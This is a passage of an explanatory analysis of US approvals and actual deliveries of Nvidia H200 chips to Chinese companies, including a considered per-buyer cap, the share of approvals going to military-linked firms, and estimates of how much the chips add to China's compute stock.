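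Officials had also considered limiting each Chinese buyer to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported in March that AMD's comparable chips would count toward that limit. Approvals for Tencent totaled 150,000, so the government either dropped the idea or applied it differently.

Not all approved chips have been delivered. A Commerce Department official testified in July that there had been "very few" shipments, and Reuters later reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping them. The Chinese government also had reasons to keep them out, and CNAS reports that Chinese customs officials told agents in January that H200s could not enter the country.

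Approvals are easy to confuse with deliveries. McGuire told Reuters that over 30 percent of the chips "sent to China" had gone to companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military. The four listed companies named in the article account for 272,000 of the 879,000 approvals, but that 31 percent is a share of approvals, not deliveries.

If each chip counts as one H100 equivalent (H100e), all the approved chips would add 49 percent to the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates are in China. If five companies received 10,000 chips each, the actual increase was about 3 percent.
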